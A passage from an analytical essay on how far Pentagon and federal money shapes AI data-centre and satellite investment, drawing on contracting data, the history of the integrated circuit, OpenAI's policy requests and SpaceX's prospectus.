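| My company prefers the commercial contracting process | 70% | 8% |

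Three-quarters of the same people had a positive opinion of the Pentagon as a customer, and nearly as many said contributing to national security was very or extremely important to their firm. Bowne invited firms that seemed to have something to sell to the military, told them he worked for the Pentagon, and relied on volunteers. Firms that wanted nothing to do with defence probably ignored the invitation. The figures therefore probably overstate how favourably firms see the Pentagon, but the complaints are more convincing because they came from people who were well disposed towards it.

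One of the most common complaints about Pentagon buying is that it is slow. Its fast track for weapons is supposed to field a working prototype within five years. Congress's auditors, the GAO, examined seven former fast-track programmes for the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) and found none ready for production or fielding, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report*. GAO's 2026 assessment added that some programmes had entered the fast track with immature technology, which delayed them later. The Pentagon can buy ordinary cloud services much faster than weapons. But five years is a very long time in AI, even if a programme stays on schedule. A company that designed a data centre around a military programme might find its chips obsolete before the programme placed an order.

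Defence money is also uncertain because Congress often fails to pass a budget by the start of the fiscal year in October. It passes a stopgap law instead, under which the Pentagon generally cannot start new programmes or increase production. A firm can win a contract and then wait months for the money. An established arms maker can survive that delay, but a start-up with a year's cash in the bank may not.

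Nearly every federal contract also lets the government end it early for its own convenience. The government then pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the company expected on the rest. If the Space Force ended its contract with Northlight, the invented satellite company, after two years, Northlight would keep the $80 million it had earned and could claim some winding-up costs, but not the profit it had hoped to make on later orders. By contrast, a commercial tenant that signs a ten-year lease on a data centre usually owes the rent whether or not it uses the building.

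A bank would therefore lend more against an AI company's ten-year lease than against a Pentagon contract. This matters a great deal for data centres, because a one-gigawatt site has a capital cost of $25 billion to $30 billion, according to S&P Global. On the other hand, the US government is very unlikely to go bankrupt, while some AI companies with ten-year leases might. Pentagon income can also last for generations, as it has for Lockheed.

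Secret work also raises costs because a data centre that handles classified files has to be isolated from public networks, and its staff need security clearances. Cloud companies make money partly by sharing machines among customers who are busy at different times. They can't rent the idle machines in a classified building to a bank or a video service, so either the Pentagon or the company has to pay for the idle hours. The largest cloud companies can afford a few such buildings because thousands of ordinary customers pay for everything else.

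### From prototype to production

A company can do well in a Pentagon trial and still never receive a large order. The national commission on AI warned that the Pentagon's contracting and budgeting would stop promising prototypes from growing into full programmes. According to GAO, the Pentagon obligated over $16 billion for prototypes and $2 billion for production in fiscal year 2024 under its flexible contracts, called other transaction agreements.

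The figures count dollars rather than projects, and the production money in any year mostly follows prototypes from earlier years, so they do not show that only one prototype in eight succeeds. More importantly, a successful prototype can move to a standard contract, and the Pentagon does not systematically track when that happens, so even it does not know how many prototypes reach production. Ten of the 18 weapon systems that GAO examined planned to make this switch, partly because standard contracts give officials a better view of the company's costs.

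From 2021 to 2024, the 50 largest production agreements received about 84% of the production money. Even a company that wins one of them cannot be sure of the business. Microsoft's headset deal with the Army was a ten-year production agreement, the kind that firms with prototypes hope to win. After the technical trouble and the cuts, the Army decided to hold a new design competition for the next version. Microsoft could absorb the setback because it had plenty of other customers, but a start-up that had built a factory for the headsets might well have gone bankrupt.

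### Telling investors what they want to hear

Critics reply that a company's public reasons prove little, because executives stress commercial demand to please investors and the press. This has happened. Before Project Maven became public, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, urged colleagues to be careful about how they discussed military uses, because she worried that weapons work would be "red meat to the media".

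Investors used to dislike military work as well. Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, co-founded Shield AI to make small drones that look inside a building before soldiers enter it. Of 30 potential investors, 29 turned the company down, and the other wanted a drone for taking selfies. After responses like these, a founder would learn to pitch consumer products.

The incentive is weaker now. Chittum's article on the October earnings also lists a $150 million investment in Firehawk Defense, which makes rocket motors, and SpaceX described its government work at length in its prospectus. Investors also don't reward every company that talks about demand for AI. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after it reported that its cloud revenue had doubled, though disappointing growth in search was a large part of the reason. Amazon's fell by about 7% after it missed analysts' forecasts and heavy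 AI spending pushed its free cash flow well below zero. Microsoft's rose by about 4%, helped by strong cloud sales. Investors seem to want civilian revenue, which is harder to invent, more than civilian promises.

US law also limits what executives can say. An executive who knowingly misleads investors about an important fact risks lawsuits and prosecution. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify its financial reports, and a wilfully false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison. However, a 1995 law largely shields forecasts from private lawsuits if the company adds suitable warnings, and executives can choose which true things to emphasise.

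WorldCom, one of the telecoms companies that went bankrupt after the fibre boom, helped to spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. In 2005 a judge sentenced its former chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, to 25 years in prison for fraud in the company's accounts, not for the claim about traffic. An AI company today would run a similar risk if it recorded Pentagon money as sales to supermarkets, but much less if it merely overestimated how much AI supermarkets will buy.

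## The view that government contracts make marginal projects possible

A company can aim mainly at civilian customers and still need a government buyer before it can build anything. People who take this view accept that executives want commercial profits, but argue that public money determines which projects go ahead. Many projects, they say, are either barely worth doing or just short of it, so a modest contract can change the decision.

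### Who takes the risk

The economist Mariana Mazzucato made the best-known version of this argument in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She holds that private firms are willing to invest only after the state has made the riskiest investments. Her main example is the iPhone. She argues that public money paid for early work on every technology that makes the phone "smart", including the internet, satellite positioning and parts of the touch screen.

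Linda Weiss, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, gave the security agencies the central part in *America Inc.?* (2014). Weiss describes a "national security state" that includes the Pentagon, the CIA, NASA, the Department of Energy and even the National Institutes of Health. To keep America's technological lead, these agencies tried purchase contracts, venture funds, and companies with mixed public and private ownership over several decades. In the early decades, civilian products were an accidental result of military research. Later, Weiss argues, agencies deliberately helped companies develop commercial products so that they could buy them cheaply and reliably off the shelf. In-Q-Tel fits this description because it wants its start-ups to have a market outside government. If Weiss is right, the security agencies may have been important even to a company with a large civilian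 business, because they wanted it to have one.

Mazzucato's critics think she credits the state with too much. In *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2015), Alberto Mingardi, who runs a free-market think tank in Milan, complains that she counts the unintended effects of government action as industrial policy. A 2020 IMF profile of Mazzucato quotes him as saying that she never proves that officials meant to produce the results she praises. In the same profile, the economist Arthur Diamond doubts that officials know enough about a problem to follow hunches towards a breakthrough.

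Mingardi's charge matters a great deal to whether governments can plan an industry, but much less here, because an Air Force that buys electronics only to guide missiles may still keep a young electronics firm alive. The bigger weakness is that Mazzucato's examples mostly show that public money was there at the start, not that it was decisive. She also chose the iPhone after it had succeeded, so we can learn little from it about how often public money achieves nothing.

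### What an early contract does

A company's cost of capital is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and taking a risk. Lenders usually ask for less than shareholders because the company must pay them first, but they lend only against income they are fairly sure of. An anchor customer, a buyer that commits early to a large purchase, supplies that kind of income. The company can then borrow more of its money at the lower rate and raise less from shareholders. Shareholders are also easier to persuade once the project has a customer.

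Suppose lenders want 6% a year and shareholders want 12%. If a company can borrow only a third of a project's cost, its financing costs an average of 10% a year. If a government contract lets it borrow two-thirds, the average falls to 8%. A project that costs $10 billion and should earn $1.1 billion a year for 20 years is worth about $9.4 billion today at 10% and about $10.8 billion at 8%. The company would therefore build it only at the lower rate, even if the contract merely replaced sales it already expected. In practice the gain is smaller, because shareholders want more than 12% when they rank behind a larger debt.

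A contract can also add income. For example, a company might be considering a satellite network that costs $10 billion. It thinks the present value of its commercial revenue, meaning what that future income is worth today, is equally likely to be $15 billion or $3 billion. The average is $9 billion, so the company does not build. If the Pentagon then offers a contract certain to be worth $2 billion, expected revenue rises to $11 billion and the company goes ahead. The company builds the network because of the contract, even though defence supplies only 18% of the expected revenue.

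If the commercial prospects were better, with revenue of either $25 billion or $3 billion, the company would build without the Pentagon, and the same contract would only add to its profit.

| Case | High revenue ($bn) | Low revenue ($bn) | Expected revenue ($bn) | Expected profit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial customers only | 15 | 3 | 9 | −1 |
| With the defence contract | 17 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
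| Better prospects, no contract | 25 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Better prospects, with the contract | 27 | 5 | 16 | 6 |

The contract is decisive only if the company expects between $8 billion and $10 billion from its commercial customers. Below that range the network fails even with the Pentagon's money, and above it the company does not need the money. Defence supplies 12.5% of expected revenue in the better case and 18% in the weaker one, but an outsider could not tell from those percentages alone which contract had mattered.

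The example assumes the contract is certain. If the company thinks there is only an even chance that Congress will keep paying, the contract is worth $1 billion to it and the network breaks even. The company also has to subtract the cost of any special equipment for the military.

The company may also be able to spend $1 billion on a trial service to measure demand, and build the full network only if the trial supports the $15 billion forecast. Even with no defence money, that plan has an expected profit of $1.5 billion, which is a 50% chance of a $5 billion profit less the cost of the trial. Whether a contract was decisive therefore depends on what else the company could have done.

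IBM faced a similar decision in the 1950s. According to Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, the company forecast sales of 250 for its model 650 computer, 50 of them to the federal government. Those 50, a fifth of the forecast and close to the 18% in the example, influenced its decision to put the machine into full development. IBM went on to sell 1,800. It would hardly have needed the government's orders had it known that, but it had to decide based on the forecast.

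### The integrated circuit

The integrated circuit is a harder test, because the government was at first almost the only buyer. The armed forces wanted smaller electronics throughout the 1950s and funded several approaches, which Slomovic (1988) describes in *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper. The Army spent $26 million on a "micromodule" programme, mainly at the electronics company RCA. The Navy tried thin films, and the Air Force tried to make solid devices that would do the work of a circuit without copying its parts. None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built a working one in the summer of 1958 without government money, though he knew that the military was interested. The next year Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, a young Californian firm, saw how to make them in quantity.

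Private customers were doubtful about integrated circuits, and IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. Two government decisions from about 1962 moved the circuits into large-scale production. NASA chose them for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of its Minuteman II missile.

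Laws (2019) recounts in *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* that Apollo's computer designers at MIT first ordered 100 circuits from Fairchild, at $43.50 each, to see whether the company could deliver. During 1963 Apollo took 60% of the integrated circuits made in the United States, and Fairchild struggled to keep up. An engineering student who worked there suggested growing a layer of silicon on the wafers. The proportion of usable circuits rose more than 25-fold, and Fairchild could then use the method for every customer.

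Makers of early semiconductor devices cut their costs by 20% to 30% each time their total output doubled, according to Mowery. Sales figures and average prices imply that the industry sold about 80,000 integrated circuits in 1962 and about 134 million in 1968. Total output therefore doubled eleven or twelve times, enough to account for the fall in the average price from $50 to $2.33. Government orders paid for the earliest circuits, which cost the most to make.

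Commercial buyers came quickly once prices fell. Electronics' *Has a Price War Broken out in Integrated Circuits?* (1964) reported that Fairchild cut the price of some circuits from $25 to $5 in May 1964. By late 1965 industrial customers could buy some circuits for a dollar, according to Electronics World (1965). The computer maker Burroughs planned to buy 20 million from Fairchild for one series of machines, 25 times as many as went into the second version of the Apollo computer. The leading chipmakers lost interest in NASA's exacting orders, and Philco, which Ford had bought, took over most of the work. The Minuteman programme had overtaken Apollo as the largest user by 1965, according to the Computer History Museum, but the government's share of the market kept falling, to 10% by 1978.

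### What historians dispute

Estimates of the government's share of integrated circuit sales are uncertain. For 1965, John Tilton's series puts it at 72%, while a table that Mowery reproduces puts it at 55%. Tilton's shares for 1962 to 1964 are estimates. The government probably did buy nearly all the early circuits, since Electronics World also later described it as the only customer at first. But much of the money was not military. If Apollo took 60% of the circuits in 1963 and the government took about 94%, then NASA, a civilian agency, bought more than all the armed forces combined.

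Historians also disagree about whether research money or orders mattered more. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry*, argue firmly that orders did. They write that private firms developed all the major breakthroughs in transistors, partly with the military market in mind. The government gave 78% of its 1959 research money to Western Electric and eight established vacuum-tube makers, which had only 37% of sales. New firms made 69% of the sales to the military. Mowery compares the prospect of a large order to a prize, for which Texas Instruments was willing to spend its own money.

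This history supports the anchor-customer argument more than Mazzucato's, which stresses public investment in the technology itself. The summary of Mazzucato's (2014) San Francisco talk wrongly credits DARPA with the microchip. Kilby and Noyce developed it with company money, the big early orders came from NASA and the Air Force, and DARPA was about six months old when Kilby built his circuit.

In the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Robert N. Noyce* (1975), Noyce gave the military limited credit. He recalled that the government had not supported Fairchild's invention and that military money had never covered more than 4% of the laboratory's research spending, but he called the military market a "stepping-stone" to commercial computers. Fairchild essentially did not bid for the Minuteman II work because it thought the timetable was impossible. Texas Instruments took the contract, which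 by Noyce's account tied up its entire capability for a couple of years and left the commercial market open to Fairchild.

Noyce had an obvious reason to credit his own firm with the success. Yet he said that the first circuits were too expensive for television sets or commercial computers, that the military would pay anything to save size and weight, and that the higher prices it paid subsidised the commercial products. If a company needs such an early buyer to reach the commercial market, that buyer's money is decisive. Fairchild might have managed without one, though more slowly, since Noyce said that profits from ordinary transistors were also paying for the work.

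Slomovic concludes that it is meaningless to ask whether the industry would have arisen anyway, perhaps a few years later, because new uses led to better chips and better chips led to new uses. That may be true of a whole industry over thirty years, but the question is a sensible one to ask about a particular company in a particular year. Langlois and Steinmueller think that without the military's money, American firms would probably have developed transistors at much the same pace, and in much the same direction, as firms in Europe and Japan. Those firms concentrated on cheaper germanium transistors for consumer goods, and the Europeans remained competitive in them until at least 1964. On this evidence, American military demand affected how fast and in what direction the technology developed more than whether it developed at all. Statistical studies of individual firms, and the cases of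 satellite companies that gained or lost a government buyer, can answer the question more directly.

The Pentagon later tried to lead the chip industry again, but it had lost most of its influence. In 1980 it began a six-year programme to develop very fast chips for weapons, with a budget of a little over $200 million. The programme lasted ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its objectives, according to Mowery. Slomovic, writing while it was still running, was more hopeful, but noted that Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, another large chipmaker, had stayed out partly because they feared that security rules would restrict their commercial sales. By then chipmakers had plenty of civilian customers, like the network with the better prospects in the worked example. Judging by the cloud companies' order books, AI data centres today resemble the chip industry of 1980 more than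 that of 1962.

### Services that only governments want

For some services, the commercial revenue in the worked example would be zero. CSIS names three: missile warning, the detection of nuclear explosions, and space control, which means protecting one's own satellites and denying an enemy the use of space. No company sells any of them today. Interceptors in orbit would also have no commercial revenue, since airlines and households have no use for them. A $10 billion network of this kind needs at least $10 billion from governments, so they are the largest payer and the network would not be built without them.

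CSIS thinks the Pentagon causes part of the problem through a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Officials look for a service with paying customers, find none, and keep using a system that the government owns and runs. Companies see that the military isn't interested in buying, so they don't invest. CSIS proposes long-term purchase orders, which commercial buyers use to commit to a fixed quantity at a fixed price, sometimes before the product exists. To use them, the Pentagon would probably need a change in the law and a source of money that could outlast a change of Congress or president. Until it has both, a company that builds for the Pentagon alone is taking a large risk.

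CSIS suggests that a company could also sell missile defence to allied governments or NATO, and that satellite operators might one day pay for protection in orbit, as shops pay for security guards. The allies would still be buying for military reasons. Satellite operators would be a commercial market, but nobody has yet shown that they would pay.

For these services, a government contract may affect who owns the satellites more than whether anyone builds them. Without a contract, there would be no private missile-warning network, but the government would still have its own. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency was also slowly building new satellites for communications and missile tracking. It had 27 in orbit in May 2025 and had expected to have roughly 170 by that October.

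## The view that companies use national security to win public help

Some critics think companies talk about national security to win public help for projects they want for commercial gain. A project that matters to national security may qualify for help that an ordinary data centre would not. Companies therefore have an incentive to stress military uses to officials, though they have often preferred to talk to investors about shoppers rather than weapons. The critics' view reverses the usual suspicion that companies hide a military purpose behind a commercial one. If they are right, a chief executive's speech about the AI race with China is poor evidence that the company built its data centres for the armed forces.

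Economists call this behaviour rent-seeking, a term Anne Krueger introduced in 1974. Firms that seek rents put effort into winning government favours instead of making better or cheaper products. They can do this without lying, by choosing the argument that officials find hardest to refuse, and national security is usually a good candidate.

### The race with China as an argument

*AI Arms Race 2.0*, published by the AI Now Institute in June 2025, is the fullest recent statement of the view. The institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that talk of an arms race with China wins American firms government support, shields them from regulation and makes them seem too important to fail. It says that since the mid-2010s, people with an interest in the industry have cited the race to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills and a bill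 on AI accountability. These proposals had little to do with weapons. More recently, the argument has helped justify subsidies and direct investment as well as lighter rules.

The institute's best example is OpenAI's 2025 argument that the freedom to train AI on copyrighted work was a matter of national security. That freedom would save the company licence fees and lawsuits even if the Pentagon never used its models.

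Glickman, Kak and Myers West (2026), in *The Great AI Grift*, find a precedent in the chip industry. Around the late 1970s, Japanese firms began to sell better chips at lower prices. Lobbyists for Intel, Fairchild and other American makers warned the Reagan administration that the economy and national security would suffer without help. In 1986 the administration threatened sanctions to secure 20% of the Japanese market for American firms. Over three presidencies, the industry also received subsidies for factories and exemptions from antitrust law.

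Civilian buyers were taking most integrated circuits by 1968, so Glickman and colleagues are wrong, at least about those chips, to believe that chips hardly reached civilian buyers before the late 1970s. The correction helps their argument, because it means that an industry selling mainly to civilians asked for help in the name of defence. But they also write that three administrations from both parties agreed to help because they believed advanced chips were central to American military power. If so, the chipmakers did not have to fool anyone, which weakens the argument.

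The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) goes further and calls public support for data centres a "corporate takeover of state capacity". "Takeover" implies that officials have lost control of policy, but they may want the same things as the companies.

### Permits, land, loans and shares

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), put many of the company's requests in a letter of 27 October 2025 to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office. Lehane wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. He called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. To help reach it, he wanted agencies to speed up environmental reviews of AI projects on federal land by considering what the construction meant for national security.

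OpenAI already had some of what it requested before it sent the letter, because President Trump had signed an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centres. But the company had also written to the White House that March, so the dates do not show who persuaded whom.

Land is a clearer case. In March 2026 the Army gave two firms exclusive rights to negotiate leases for commercial data centres on its bases, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle wanted about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre company CyrusOne about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Both sides gave security reasons. The Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, called AI a "strategic asset", and an executive at KKR, one of CyrusOne's owners, said that leadership in the AI race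 would depend largely on who could build fastest. The firms must pay for everything, and the leases were not final at that date.

The U.S. Air Force has offered land at five bases for AI data centres. In *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, it says that the centres "will primarily support commercial use" and that it neither requires nor guarantees any military use of them. Where it can, it will move the base fence so that the centres' staff need not pass through military security. In return it gets cash or services, and priority use of a developer's dedicated power supply if the grid fails. For a similar offer of land in Alaska, it expects at least fair market value. The help companies get in these cases is a large site and a willing landlord rather than cheap rent.

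Loans from the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital fit the view less well. Every applicant has a reason to mention security, sincerely or not, because the office must consider it. But LeoLabs won its conditional loan for radar tracking, which has an obvious military use. A $1 billion loan from a civilian department is a better example for Glickman and colleagues. The Trump administration backed the loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply power for Microsoft's data centres. The plant's owner, Constellation, had announced the restart and the sale of power to Microsoft about a year before it got the loan.

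A government can ask for shares in a company in return for public help. Intel had sought grants for American chip factories, partly by arguing that the country should not depend on foreign plants for chips its weapons need. In August 2025 the government used grants it had already awarded to Intel as payment for a 10% stake, so Intel gave up shares for money it had already been promised.

*Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Trump would meet AI companies about a plan to give Americans equity in them, though no legal mechanism for this existed. The next month, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of itself, worth about $42 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. The company was facing scrutiny in Washington over misuse of advanced models and over who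 would gain from the industry's wealth. An offer of that size looks more like an attempt to win goodwill than a request for help, and defence does not seem to have been the reason for it.

The security argument has hurt the industry most through export rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule limiting sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world, to stop China from obtaining them through other countries. Nvidia and Oracle, which would lose sales, objected. Oracle also made a security argument against the rule, warning that it would give Chinese competitors much of the world market. In May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

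Companies have had the least success with their request for relief from state law. Lehane asked for companies that cooperate with the federal centre for testing AI models to be exempt from state laws on the safety of the most advanced models. He wrote that a patchwork of state rules on national security would weaken America's lead. The Senate had already rejected a broader measure in 2025, voting 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. According to Glickman and colleagues, the White House was pushing for a federal override again in April 2026.

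### OpenAI and the federal backstop

The most valuable request in Lehane's letter was for the government to extend a tax credit that Congress had created for companies that build chip factories in the United States. The credit is now worth 35% of the cost, and Lehane wanted it to cover AI data centres and makers of servers and grid equipment as well. OpenAI was then planning to invest $500 billion in American sites with its partners. The credit would have been worth $175 billion if all of that spending had qualified, though much of it might not have. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found that federal agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under new AI contracts between September 2023 and March 2026. A company that only wanted public money would therefore have had much more to gain from tax credits than from the Pentagon.

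Few people noticed the letter until OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025. She said OpenAI was looking for an "ecosystem" of banks, private equity and perhaps government to finance its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*. She mentioned a "backstop", meaning a promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, and replied "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

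A federal guarantee would be worth a lot even if the government never paid out, because lenders charge less when the Treasury shares the risk. OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, so cutting the interest rate on that debt by one percentage point would save about $1 billion a year. Taxpayers would carry part of the risk of a company that had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, with annual revenue of roughly $20 billion.

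Friar corrected herself that night in a post quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*: "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments." She added that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", which was about American strength in technology. So she withdrew the request but kept the national argument. Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote the next day that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout of AI".

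On 7 November Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) drew attention to OpenAI's October letter. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, then wrote to Sacks and Kratsios. She suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to rescue it, and wrote that it had asked for loan guarantees that could prop up its data centres (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). This slightly overstates the October letter, in which Lehane asked for grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers of things like transformers and copper, and for a tax credit for data centres.

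Altman's denial was therefore consistent with the October letter, but it was narrower than it sounded, because he did not give up the tax credit. In a second letter, this time to Altman, Warren (2026) pointed out that he had also not rejected guarantees for the industry as a whole, from which OpenAI would benefit. She quoted the company's letter of March 2025, which had asked for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for firms building AI infrastructure. Given that request, Friar's remark looks less like a slip and more like a plainer restatement of it. When Warren sent her second letter, dated 28 January 2026, Sacks had not replied to the first.

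A private company, Nvidia, later supplied a guarantee. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to rent about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity in Pike County, Ohio, from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that Nvidia will guarantee up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments. In exchange, the site will use only Nvidia's equipment. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) had put the figure under discussion in July at US$250 billion. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), Nvidia's finance chief said in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way.

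Nvidia can afford this for now, since its profit over the last two reported quarters was larger than the whole guarantee. But the profit comes from selling AI chips, so a collapse in demand for AI could leave OpenAI unable to pay the rent just as Nvidia became less able to cover it. Sacks's promise would face its real test then. Amba Kak, who co-directs AI Now, thinks the government is already "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what", as she put it in the AI Now Institute's *Did Sam Altman accidentally admit that the AI bubble is here?*

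The government did help the Ohio project in other ways. Part of the site is Energy Department land where a plant once enriched uranium. US officials say Japan is funding 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power there under its 2025 trade deal with Washington. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026) lists American leadership in the global AI race among the aims. Newsday reported that officials also mentioned national security research as one use of the site. OpenAI (2026) gave mostly commercial reasons when it announced the lease. It said it needed the capacity to train models and serve growing demand, and that it would pay from revenue and investors' capital.

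### Officials who believe the argument

Defenders of the companies reply that officials favour the security argument because they believe it. Their main evidence is the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Its infrastructure section, one of three, proposes exempting many data-centre projects from lengthy environmental reviews, opening federal land to data centres and the power plants that supply them, strengthening the grid and bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States. It also calls for high-security data centres for the military and the intelligence agencies. On this reasoning, a country that trains and runs the best models on its own soil can give its armed forces better tools without depending on anyone else for them. A data centre that serves shoppers today would also be useful to that country, because the government could turn to it in a crisis.

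AI Now's account supports part of this reply. The institute traces much of the present policy to the Biden administration, which issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024 and wanted AI infrastructure built faster. The same administration restricted chip exports over the objections of Nvidia and Oracle, so its officials cared about more than pleasing the industry.

The Trump administration's motives are harder to judge. Kratsios used to be an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI companies, and Glickman and colleagues write that Sacks kept stakes in nearly 450 companies that his policies would help. An official with such interests can still believe that the US is in a race with China, and the interests probably make that easier to believe.

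The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the legal shops were closed. In AI policy a single company may have both motives. Lehane may well believe that the United States needs more electricity to stay ahead of China, and OpenAI would profit from the electricity whether or not he does.

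The terms of the help are some evidence about which motive matters more. The Air Force reserves electricity for a blackout, but it has not reserved part of each data centre on its land for its own use, as it could if it wanted the land to produce computing power for defence. Officials could answer that the country's total computing power matters more. The terms of the government's Intel shares are stricter, because some of the shares depend on Intel's work for the Pentagon. A tax credit for any data centre, with no duty to serve the government in an emergency, would be closer to an ordinary subsidy.

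A company's response to security policies that would cost it money is also evidence of its motives. A firm that cites China to get faster permits but opposes every limit on selling chips is probably thinking mostly of sales, although it may honestly believe that the limits backfire. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the danger of authoritarian states dominating military AI as a reason to speed up American leadership. Yet in 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The defence secretary labelled it a supply chain risk, which Denford and colleagues say effectively ended its federal work. A company that talked about security only to please officials would probably have given way.

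The best evidence of motive would come from private talks between companies and officials. Warren asked both the White House and OpenAI for the dates, participants and summaries of any discussions about federal support. The security motive would be hard to dismiss if those records showed that officials had described a military shortage of computing power and then looked for companies to fill it. Records of a company that needed cheaper loans and tried several arguments before settling on one about China would support the critics' view.

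## How large the military share of the money is

The armed forces pay for well under half of what the highest-spending companies build, although a common claim is that they pay for most of it. The claim is closer to the truth for some much smaller firms. Records of private talks rarely become public, but listed companies publish accounts, from which outsiders can often work out a project's largest payer. The accounts don't settle whether a project needed defence money, since even a small contract can be decisive.

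### Finding the government in SpaceX's accounts

Under US accounting rules, a public company must disclose any customer that supplies 10% or more of its revenue, but doesn't have to name it. The rules treat the whole federal government as one customer. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus filed on 3 June, reports in a note on "concentration of risk" that "Customer A" supplied 25.2% of the company's revenue in 2023, 24.2% in 2024 and 20.9% in 2025. No other customer supplied more than 10%.

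Customer A is almost certainly the US government. SpaceX says elsewhere in the prospectus that federal agencies supplied about one-fifth of its 2025 revenue, and only one customer is large enough to match that share. 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026) also identifies Customer A as the government. The amounts are each percentage multiplied by that year's revenue.

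| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue ($bn) | 10.4 | 14.0 | 18.7 |
| US government share | 25.2% | 24.2% | 20.9% |
| US government payments ($bn) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Highest possible share without X and xAI | 35% | 30% | 25% |

The government paid SpaceX about 50% more in 2025 than in 2023, but its share of the company's revenue fell because revenue from other customers nearly doubled.

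The last row corrects for a merger. In February 2026 SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, which already owned the social network X. Because Musk controlled all of them, SpaceX's accounts add the revenue of X and xAI to every earlier year. As Washington Technology pointed out, this makes the government look less important to the rocket and satellite business than it was. X and xAI brought in $3.2 billion in 2025, which leaves $15.5 billion in revenue for the rocket and satellite business. If all the government's money went to that business, it made up 25% of the business's revenue. The true figure is slightly lower, because SpaceX also reported some government revenue in its AI division. The Pentagon had given xAI an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

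### How much of it is military

The $3.9 billion came from civilian agencies as well as the armed forces. Phillips (2026), in *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam*, lists the main sources as NASA, the Department of War, the General Services Administration (which buys for other parts of the government) and certain intelligence agencies.

SpaceX does not publish how much of its government revenue is military, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. The "Launch & Development" revenue line covers spacecraft and missions for government space programmes, such as Dragon capsule flights to the International Space Station. It came to $1.5 billion in 2025, most of it probably from NASA. Subtracting it from the government's payments leaves $2.4 billion, or about 13% of SpaceX's revenue. This estimate could easily be wrong by several hundred million dollars in either direction, since NASA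 also buys ordinary launches and the military pays for some development.

The 13% is an average across businesses that have little in common. Households are Starlink's largest source of revenue. They paid $7.2 billion in 2025, or 63% of the revenue of the division that runs it.

The US government is probably the largest outside customer of SpaceX's rocket business. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 national security launches in 2025, according to Washington Technology. At roughly $70 million each, about the commercial price of a Falcon 9 launch, they would have earned some $0.8 billion. Adding NASA work brings the government's share to $2.3 billion of the division's $4.1 billion in sales. The 11 launches were 7% of Falcon 9's 165 flights that year. Most of the others carried SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, and those flights do not count as sales.

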